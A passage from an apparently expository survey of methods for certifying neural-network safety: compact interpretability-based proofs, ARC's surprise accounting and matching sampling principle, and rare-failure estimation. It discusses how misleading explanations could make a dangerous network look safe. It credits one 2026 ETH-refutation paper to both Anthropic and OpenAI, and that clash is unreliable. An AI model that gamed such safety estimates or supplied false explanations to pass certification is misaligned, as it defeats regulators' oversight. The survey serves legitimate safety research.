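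Chan and Xu's main result is a reason for caution about such conjectures, because it shows that a seemingly similar problem can lack the gap. Uriel Feige conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can strongly refute most random 3SAT formulas when the number of clauses is a large constant times n. Chan and Xu disproved the quantum version, in which each constraint forbids a random quantum state of three quantum bits instead of one combination of true and false. Their algorithm looks for pairs of constraints that share one quantum bit. Many of these pairs conflict in a way that ordinary clauses cannot, and the algorithm uses these conflicts to refute the instance.

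The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects only the sparse end of the curve. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) works for every formula, but with n^1.4 clauses the older methods for random formulas were already much faster. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) calculate that when the number of clauses per variable is bounded, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment for any formula small enough to write down.

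### Three prices for a verifier

The length of a safety verifier's explanation, the time to check it and the time to find it are separate quantities. ARC's conjecture limits only the first two, so it could be true even if finding an explanation for a large network were as hopeless as finding the certificate for the 251-million-clause formula.

The observed error also depends on how hard explanations are to find. Suppose a standard guarantees that 95% of safe networks have a working explanation, but developers can find it for only one in ten of those. Then 90.5% of safe networks would go uncertified. A regulator could not tell from a failed application whether the network was unsafe, had no explanation, or had one that nobody had found. Anyone who sets a limit on missing proofs should therefore also specify how much computation developers may use to look for them.

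Whoever made the object may not need to search. A person who deliberately writes 16-clause contradictions into a formula can list them while writing it, but someone who receives only the finished formula has to search for them. ARC hopes that building explanations during training will give a similar advantage.

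## Tightening the guarantee over inputs with longer proofs

A user of a trained network needs to know p, the share of inputs on which it may misbehave. If a proof shows that the network answers correctly on at least a share b of inputs, then p is at most 1 − b. Running the network on every possible input (brute force) gives the exact figure but is rarely practical. Since 2024, researchers have looked for shorter proofs based on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a trained network's weights produce its answers.

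### Finding the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with 151 tiny transformers. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each has 8,320 weights and no ReLU neurons. The networks average 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

The main component is an *attention head*. It gives each of the four numbers a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and blends information about the numbers according to their shares. Gross and colleagues found that raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its share relative to the others by about e^1.24, or 3.4. If the input is 50, 20, 47, 10, 50 gets about 41 times the share of 47, and nearly 98% of the total. The head then copies the number with the largest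 share to the output. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only one input in 7,000 has only numbers that small.

### Proof length and proved accuracy

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is the record of that calculation for one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 such calculations and also tried them on networks that find the largest of up to 20 numbers.

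| Numbers in the input | Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 99.92% |
| 4 | Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 99.92% |
| 4 | Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 99.92% |
| 4 | Sub-cubic, with the cheapest attention check | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 99.92% |
| 20 | Brute force | 2¹⁴⁸ | too long to run | about 99.5% |
| 20 | Cubic | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | about 99.5% |
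| 20 | Sub-cubic | 2²⁴ | 56.1% | about 99.5% |

For four numbers, brute force needs about four million times as many operations as the cubic proof. That ratio may be too high, because the brute-force estimate implies eight million operations per input, whereas a direct count for a network this small gives about 70,000. Using the direct count, the ratio is still over 30,000. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

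The guarantees on p are weak, however. The cubic proof for four numbers shows only that p is at most 4.7%, nearly 60 times the true error rate of 0.08%. Testing could support the same limit at 95% confidence with 64 error-free runs, though a proof doesn't depend on which inputs are sampled. The proof also bounds the accuracy on separate groups of inputs, so a user whose inputs follow a different distribution can reweight the groups. The proofs ignore rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

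### How understanding shortens a proof

The cubic proof relies on the head computing a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network's output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. The proof can therefore certify the input 50, 20, 47, 10 by checking simpler inputs such as 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 47, 47, 10, which keep the largest number and the last number and use only one other value. They keep the last number because the network produces its answer at that position. The order of the other numbers has little effect, so the proof assumes the worst order.

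This leaves about 64³ combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other number, times the number of possible copy counts. The exponent stays at 3 however long the input is, while brute force on 20 numbers must check 64²⁰ inputs.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of the three numbers. A number well below the largest gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. The explanation therefore gives the verifier a table of gaps, usually between 1 and 5. If the largest number is 50 and the gap is 4, the verifier treats any other number up to 46 as if it were the worst one in that range. If another number is from 47 to 49, the verifier counts the input as a failure. This rules out about 7% of inputs in the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely.

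The simplest way to find the gaps takes longer than brute force, but the extra time does not lengthen the proof, because the verifier only has to check the table.

Considering parts of the network separately can also lower the accuracy that a proof guarantees. Suppose one part adds y to a score, where y is either 0 or 10, and another part subtracts the same y. The total is always 0. But a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately combines 0 from the first with −10 from the second, although no input produces both. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average behaviour of one part into the other before they take the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, for about the same number of operations.

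A more accurate explanation of the network also gives a better bound without making the proof longer. Some of the proofs replace the matrix behind the attention scores with a simpler one, in which a number's score depends almost entirely on its size. The networks whose actual matrix was closest to this simpler form tended to have the highest proved accuracy.

### Why small errors compound

The simplified matrix leaves out a small remainder that looks like random noise. The remainder is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out would show how small it is. The shortest proofs have to avoid that multiplication, so they bound the remainder using the size of each matrix.

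In these networks, each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If each term is about 0.1 in size and the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is usually about 0.6. A proof that uses only the sizes has to allow for 3.2, nearly six times as much. Over three multiplications in a row, this overestimate grows to a factor of about 180. In a network 10,000 numbers wide, each multiplication would contribute a factor of about 100.

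Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding the remainder in their main network. The last column of the table gives each bound in steps. One step is the typical difference in score between neighbouring numbers, such as 49 and 50.

| Method | Error in a score difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply only some of them together | 5.67 | 0.8 |
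| Use the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Combine row-by-row bounds for each matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Use the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is about a quarter of a step, so it rarely changes the answer. But a proof that has to allow for an error of 14 steps can't rule out that 40 gets a larger share than 53. It can certify an input only if every other number equals the largest or is at least about 14 below it. About 40% of inputs qualify, which is consistent with the 31.6% that the attention check using the least compute certifies. A proof that has to allow for 390 steps certifies almost no inputs, because 390 is greater than the whole range from 0 to 63.

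Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel across the layers of a network. If so, better interpretability alone would not make these proofs work for large networks.

### Modular addition and permutations

Two follow-ups in 2024 extended the method to networks with ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. It has a block of 512 ReLU neurons, called an MLP. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate the area under the curve.

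The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the positions and widths of the rectangles are enough to bound the error. The bound holds over all 3,481 inputs, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The bound on relative error is 48% to 70%, while the true error is 3% to 5%. Overlaps between rectangles partly cancel the gaps, but Yip and colleagues could not find a computationally efficient way to prove how much. These figures describe the output of one component and do not give a value for p.

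Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain bounds on accuracy. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier works in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation π to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It runs the idealised network once. The symmetry of the task means that a single run shows how far the correct answer leads the others on every input.
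3. It bounds the difference between the real and idealised networks, and certifies each input for which this difference is smaller than the lead.

A misleading π can lower the bound but never make it falsely high, so this verifier is errorless. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and proved nothing for about half. Many of the networks it failed on did not work the way π described. The bound averaged 91.7% over the 55 networks with no known mismatch with π.

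Proofs can therefore also be used to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that they are useful for this because they measure both accuracy and simplicity. An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% in every case. Wu and colleagues caution that this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a partly correct explanation can fail if the proof built from it is too pessimistic.

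### What researchers could prove by 2026

Newer work tries to find explanations automatically and applies them to larger models. One approach uses *crosscoders*, which are networks trained to describe another network's activity at many layers with a single list of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof, and tests the main error term on a language model with 33 million parameters. The error grows from layer to layer according to

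error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error from one layer. The resulting bound is empty for the whole model, though not for a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for on average 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the model almost as accurately. Explanations can thus be trained to be easier to prove, but this has not yet produced a useful bound for a complete language model.

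Another approach is to find a *circuit*, a small part of a network that behaves like the whole. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) instead prove that its output scores stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a small region around given images. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verification tool α,β-CROWN to check whether the two sets of scores can differ by more than δ. They start with the full network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes this check.

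The table shows their results for small image classifiers. A component is a neuron in the digit classifier, and in the others it is a *filter*, a group of neurons that share weights.

| Images | Sampled circuit: components, time | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Proved circuit: components, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13, 0.3 seconds | 19% | 16, 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 16, 0.2 seconds | 47% | 19, 50 minutes |
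| Traffic signs | 29, 0.1 seconds | 28% | 30, 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 6, 0.01 seconds | 10% | 7, 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so nearly all the extra burden is computing time. Finding a shorter explanation takes even more time. For a network with n components, a rough search takes about log n calls to the verification tool, and trying to remove each component in turn takes n. Repeating those removals until the verifier rejects every remaining one can take n² calls.

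A proved circuit could simplify later proofs. If its top score exceeds the second-highest by more than 2δ throughout the region, the full network must assign the same label there. But the guarantee covers only inputs close to the chosen images, so it doesn't provide a value of p for ordinary use.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verification to GPT-2 and other small language models, one layer at a time. It studies *replacement networks*, which imitate part of a model using features that people can label. The paper bounds how far the imitation can be from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. In GPT-2 this bound grows in later layers. Deliberate attacks also find larger errors there, so the verification method is not the only cause. Retraining one replacement network with verification in mind cut the proved bound on its error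 by about 90%.

Even after retraining, the proof could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would survive every synonym replacement. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of single-synonym replacements. Their tools can't yet track a set of inputs through the whole model, so they estimate the possible inputs to each layer separately. The certificates for individual layers therefore don't combine into a guarantee about the whole model.

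### Surprise accounting

ARC helped fund the first compact proofs but concluded that proofs won't work as a long-term approach for large networks. Its main objection, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including accidental ones. ARC's alternative, a *heuristic explanation*, assumes that parts are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. For the networks that find the largest number, heuristic explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

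ARC judges such an explanation by its *total surprise*, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the features of the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. A feature with two equally likely forms counts as one bit. The second term measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is once we know the explanation.

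ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits that always outputs 1. The inputs feed into two halves with seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines the halves. Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could produce a 0 or a 1, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The first clue, that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND, takes one bit to state. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

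The second clue is a pattern in the NOT gates. Corresponding places in the two halves always differ in the first layer and always match in later layers. Stating this for 15 pairs of places takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of a 1 from 75% to 78.125%.

Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This costs seven more bits and completes the explanation, because one half always computes the opposite of the other. A smaller circuit works in the same way:

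(a AND b) OR (NOT a OR NOT b)

The second bracket is 1 exactly when the first is 0, so the output is always 1.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| AND and OR gates are swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second clue barely reduces the total, but it makes the third one possible. A circuit with this layout and random gates would match the full pattern about once in 2²³ (eight million) attempts, which is far more likely than 256 coin tosses all landing heads.

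Surprise accounting also helps decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by copying one random half and negating it, so no better explanation should exist, barring a fluke. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list may be the best explanation. ARC hopes to explain real networks by giving explanations adjustable parameters and tuning these to minimise total surprise.

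### What a proof and a heuristic explanation promise about p

Suppose an output of 0 counts as misbehaviour in ARC's circuit. The heuristic estimate of p is 25% after the first clue and 21.9% after the second. Neither clue proves that the circuit ever outputs 1. The third clue completes a proof that p is 0, and the two methods agree.

Heuristic explanations and proofs can give very different results for rare failures. For example, a network might misbehave only if 20 internal checks all fail, where each check fails on half of all inputs. If nobody has pointed out a connection between the checks, a heuristic explanation treats them as independent and estimates the probability of misbehavior, p, as 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. From the same information, a proof can establish only that p is at most 50%.

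If the checks are independent, the estimate is correct and the proved limit is of little use. If all 20 are copies of one check, p is 50% and the estimate is too low by a factor of about 500,000. Missing information therefore makes a proved limit looser than it needs to be, but it can make an estimate from a heuristic explanation far too low. A standard based on heuristic explanations needs to count the resulting false acceptances in ε.

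ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the estimates reliable. Someone other than the developer would have to do or check that search, because a developer could make a network look safer by not mentioning that the checks are copies.

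## Tightening the guarantee over inputs with more computation

Heuristic explanations can estimate p where a proof gives no useful bound, but the estimate also needs a standard of accuracy. ARC's benchmark is random sampling, running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. An explanation is useful only if its estimate is at least as good as sampling's for the same amount of computation.

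The quantity to estimate is the network's average output. To connect this with safety, ARC imagines attaching a detector that reads the network's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average output of the combined system is then p. (The detector can also be wrong, which ARC treats as a separate problem.)

### The matching sampling principle

If someone averages N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. An error of about τ standard deviations therefore takes 1/τ² runs, or 10,000 for τ = 1%. ARC conjectures that an estimator G can do at least as well by reading the network and an explanation π. In the first version of this *matching sampling principle*, every type of network has an estimator G, and every network of that type has an explanation π, such that:

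- The length of π is at most a constant times the number of parameters.
- G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/τ² runs of the network.
- (G's estimate − true average)² ≤ τ² × variance of the output.
- G is "mechanistic".

The same π has to work for every τ, so a user can get a more accurate estimate just by running G for longer. Halving τ quadruples the time G is allowed.

ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple estimate gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, ARC expects some structure to explain it. For instance, only the first ten input bits may matter, and 49% of their 1,024 settings may happen to produce a 1. The explanation then specifies those ten bits, and G checks as many of their settings as it has time for, counting each unchecked setting as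 0.5.

Suppose the 1,024 outputs behave like coin tosses. With time for ten runs, G's expected squared error is about 1/4,100, compared with 1/40 for sampling. With 512 runs the figures are 1/8,192 and 1/2,048, and with 1,024 runs G makes no error at all. The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where it is a factor of four. Because the gap can be this modest, ARC conjectures only that G can match sampling. (The counterexample that Hilton and colleagues reported concerns the stronger claim that analysis always does slightly better.)

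### What counts as mechanistic

Without the last condition, G could just sample inputs, and the principle would be trivially true. ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it deduces the average from the way the network computes, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the estimate based on π is 0 for a network with n input bits, and G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets a 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because the runs provide information about only those 100 inputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, G needs an explanation of why in order to estimate the average correctly.

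According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, G may still choose at random which inputs to check; what matters is how it uses the results. A mechanistic estimate need not be accurate. In an example from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a model has to choose between ten numbers. Before any analysis, one might estimate its accuracy as 10%, which is mechanistic but very crude.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and the word can be hard to apply even to ARC's own work. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) sometimes compute a simple average by evaluating a function at 100 chosen points, which they concede is arguably not mechanistic. A safety standard could test an estimator's accuracy and running time, but not yet whether it is mechanistic.

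### Three rare conditions

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Then p is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples on average. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately. ARC estimates that this takes about 3 million samples in total.

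Three million samples is a bare minimum. A one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples, and if any of the three conditions never appears, the estimate of p is zero. All three appear only about 25% of the time. With 100 million samples for each condition, the typical error is about 10% per condition and 17% for the product. That is 300 million samples in total, still billions of times fewer than 10¹⁸.

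As with the 20 internal checks, the estimate is far too low if the conditions tend to occur together. Checking all three on the same 100 million inputs would reveal conditions that always occur together. But if some shared cause triggered all three on one input in ten billion, those samples would probably include no such input, and p would be 100 million times the estimate. Only knowledge of the network's structure can rule out such a cause.

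### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The first version of the principle is flawed because π can contain the network's average output. G can then meet the limits on length, time and error by copying that number, which requires no understanding of the network.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input c, called the context, which is drawn at random after π is fixed. G has to estimate the average output over x for that c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in π. In a chatbot, c might be the start of a conversation and x the user's next message.

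The accuracy condition becomes an average over contexts:

E over c [ (G's estimate − average over x)² ] ≤ τ² × E over c [ variance over x ]

ARC does not ask for accuracy in every context, because the context c could describe an arbitrary program, and π could not explain a program chosen after π was written. The repaired principle therefore allows large errors in rare contexts. The squared error can exceed 100 times the limit on its average in up to 1% of contexts, and an attacker may be able to choose the context.

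### Building the explanation during training

A useful explanation must also be possible to find. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle pairs each training algorithm T with an explaining algorithm E. Both receive the same random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. While T adjusts the network, E builds π from the same steps, and its running time is at most a constant multiple of T's. The error is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. If E takes as long as T, the total computation is twice that of training alone, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

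G does not have to check that π is true. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can record this in π, but there may be no short proof of it, so G has to accept it unchecked. That is reasonable if the person using G also ran E. But if a regulator receives π from a developer, a false explanation could make a dangerous network look safe.

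ARC says that a version with checkable explanations would have to multiply the time allowed for G by the number of parameters in the network. For a network with a billion parameters, an estimate that would have taken as long as a million runs could take as long as 10¹⁵ runs. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible. It might be more practical for a regulator to supervise the training run and make sure that the developer uses E correctly.

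Nobody has such an E for realistic networks. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

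ARC has tried the principle first on problems with random parameters, where there is no learned structure and G needs no explanation.

One problem starts with k random planes through the centre of a sphere and asks how much of the sphere's surface lies on a chosen side of all of them. This is the same as asking how often every neuron in a single layer of k ReLU neurons is off. For ten planes, treating them as independent gives 1/1,024, but the true share depends on the angles between them. ARC's method handles one plane at a time:

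1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply it by a function that is 1 on the chosen side of the next plane and 0 on the other side.
3. Replace the product with the closest polynomial of low degree, and return to step 2 until no planes remain.

The estimate is the average of the final polynomial. A larger budget allows a higher degree d, up to the largest for which nᵈ ≤ 1/τ², where n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 samples allows degree 2.

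ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this approach to counting the solutions of random 3SAT formulas. For both problems, the methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They compare less well with sampling when estimating the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

If the entries are +1 and −1 instead, G can trivially match the accuracy of sampling. The permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix is a sum of 10! = 3,628,800 products, each of which is +1 or −1, and the products are uncorrelated. If G outputs zero as its estimate of their average, its expected squared error is 1/3,628,800. A sampler would need about 3.6 million draws, as many as there are products, to do as well.

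### Random networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, because training starts from random weights. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Their inputs follow a normal distribution.

The algorithm, *cumulant propagation*, describes the values in each layer by their *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and works out those of each layer in turn, without ever running the network.

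For example, suppose two neurons each receive a normally distributed sum with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, each output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds the first output to −0.5 times the second, so its sum has mean 0.20. If the two outputs are uncorrelated, the sum has variance 0.43, and treating it as normal gives a mean of 0.37 after the next ReLU. If their covariance is 0.1, the sum has variance 0.33 and the mean after the ReLU is 0.34. An algorithm that ignored covariances would give 0.37 in both cases. Third-order cumulants correct for the sum not being quite normal.

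For networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order τ² in time proportional to n/τ². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/τ², so for wide enough networks the algorithm is faster by a factor of about n. The proof requires τ to be no larger than about 1/n and covers only polynomial activation functions, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to others. The error is an average over random weights, so the error for a particular network may be larger.

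The tests used ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, with 17 billion samples to find the true averages. The best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling because the public Python code is not optimised.

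Deeper networks need more computation for the same gain in accuracy. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with L hidden layers, its squared error is at most about (L/n)^K, ignoring a factor that depends on K. With n = 256 and L = 8, raising K by one should therefore divide the squared error by about 32. But it also multiplies the work by roughly 256, which would be enough for a sampler to divide its squared error by 256.

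In 2026 ARC launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to find better methods, expecting the best ones to be mechanistic. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the most successful methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one new mechanistic method had 77% less squared error than third-order cumulant propagation, but 7.94 times the squared error of sampling at carefully spaced inputs. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

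### Trained networks and real inputs

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so tracking only the lowest orders may no longer work. ARC hopes G can use π to choose which high-order cumulants to track as well, and that E can update π after each training step.

ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. A polynomial can approximate the value that enters the final activation function. The explanation lists the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes E can learn during training. It has room for all the necessary coefficients as long as 1/τ² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. G then has to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. It can do this by brute force if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but ARC had not found an efficient method for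 more moderate widths when it described the work in 2025.

ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes good estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The models in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands those with up to 32.

No formula describes what people will ask a chatbot, so *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that developers have to learn this from samples. It argues that training may have shaped a model to look safe, whereas nothing has optimised people's questions to deceive anyone. Developers could therefore fit a distribution to real inputs and analyse the model mechanistically on it. An estimate of p would then also depend on how well that distribution captures rare inputs.

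### Estimating rare failures

In earlier work on this problem at ARC, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate the probability that a small language model produces a particular rare output. Some of their methods used importance sampling to find inputs that lead to the output. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to its extremes. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes how the team then moved to simpler networks and the matching sampling principle.

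In the 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues returned to rare events, using random networks. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and grouped the results by the true probability.

Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with probabilities around one in 570,000, which would occur on average once in 100 times that many samples. Plain sampling would need about 6.3 million samples to do as well, or 1,100 times the computation. The algorithm outperformed every other method for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million. For much rarer events, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

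This is a large saving, but the networks were untrained, and one in 57 million is still more than 1,000 times the 10⁻¹¹ needed to make even one failure unlikely in a billion queries.

### Why guessing zero can match sampling

When the output is 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), which is about p when p is small. The first version of the principle therefore allows a squared error of about τ²p. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is within this limit whenever p is below about τ². So always returning zero meets the limit whenever 1/τ² samples would probably contain no failures.

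The table shows this for τ = 0.1%, which corresponds to a million samples.

| True p | Error allowed | Error from guessing zero | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |

An estimate of zero meets the accuracy condition in the last two rows, even though a network that fails 100 times is much less safe than one that almost certainly never fails. If G's estimate is zero, the condition shows only that p is at most about τ². To establish that p is below 10⁻¹¹, G would need as much time as about 100 billion runs take. An estimator that only matches sampling therefore takes about as long as testing.

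Random contexts make the condition somewhat harder to satisfy. Suppose one context in a million leads to failure half the time and the rest never do. The squared error from guessing zero then equals the average variance, so guessing zero doesn't meet the condition for any τ below 1. But it still meets the condition if the failure rate is below about τ² in every context, which might be the case if rare failures can occur in any conversation.

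ARC knows that sampling is useless for such small probabilities, and Wu and colleagues included guessing zero among their baselines. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, as in the example with three conditions. The principle doesn't guarantee this. In that example, with τ = 0.1%, any estimate between 0 and 10⁻¹² is accurate enough, so G could pass without accounting for the three conditions.

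### An error measure for safety

Error can instead be measured as a fraction of p. Guessing zero then always has an error of 100%, which let Wu and colleagues show that their algorithm was better than guessing zero. But relative error penalizes underestimates too little. An estimate that is 1,000 times too low has an error of 99.9%, slightly less than the 100% error of an estimate that is twice p.

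A measure based on the ratio of p to the estimate q avoids this. An example is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is zero when q = p. It is 0.19 when q is twice p, 5.9 when q is 1,000 times p, and 992 when q is one-thousandth of p. It grows without limit as q approaches zero.

To certify a network, though, a user needs an upper limit on p more than a best estimate. G could output a limit U, and the standard could require

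Pr over networks [ some π makes G output U < p ] ≤ ε

The phrase "some π" covers misleading explanations. An estimator that always returned U = 1 would satisfy this condition, so the standard should also require that most networks have an explanation that brings U within, say, a factor of ten of p.

A mean squared error can provide such a limit for networks from the same distribution, if the explanations are honest. Let e be the square root of the mean squared error over networks. Then p exceeds G's estimate by more than e/√ε for at most a fraction ε of networks. With ε = 1%, this margin is 10e, so certifying that p is at most 10⁻¹¹ requires e to be at most 10⁻¹², even if G's estimate is zero. If p averages 10⁻¹² over the networks, an estimator that only matches sampling needs the time of about 10¹² runs to reach that error.

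Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% increases the margin to 100e. To keep the margin the same, the error e has to be ten times smaller, which takes 100 times as many runs. The computation this method needs is therefore proportional to 1/ε, unless G can use the network's structure to reach the same error with less computation than sampling.

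## Extending a guarantee from most cases to every case

However small p is, an attacker who knows one bad input can send it every time. But for some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to build one that is almost certain to be right on any given input. The new program runs the original on other inputs and combines the outputs.

### Random self-reducibility

A function is *random self-reducible* if one can work out its value at any input from its values at other inputs that each look random. Linear functions are the simplest case. Suppose f multiplies each of ten numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results modulo 101, and a program P computes f correctly on 99% of inputs. To find f(x), choose a random input r and compute

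P(x + r) − P(r)

If both replies are right, their difference is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Whatever x is, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input, so each reply is wrong with probability 1% and the result is wrong with probability at most 2%. The majority answer of 15 attempts, each with a new r, is wrong with probability less than one in a billion.

Repetition works here because the random shift makes an error depend on the coin tosses rather than on the input. P may be wrong on x, but the procedure almost never runs P on x.

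The same reasoning gives a general rule for the tolerable error. If a method needs q replies, and each query on its own looks like a random input, the chance that any reply is wrong is at most q × p. A majority vote needs this to be below ½, so p has to be below 1/(2q). The queries may depend on one another, because the bound only adds up their separate chances of error. (Instance checkers, which turn wrong answers into "don't know", need an accurate program for the same reason.)

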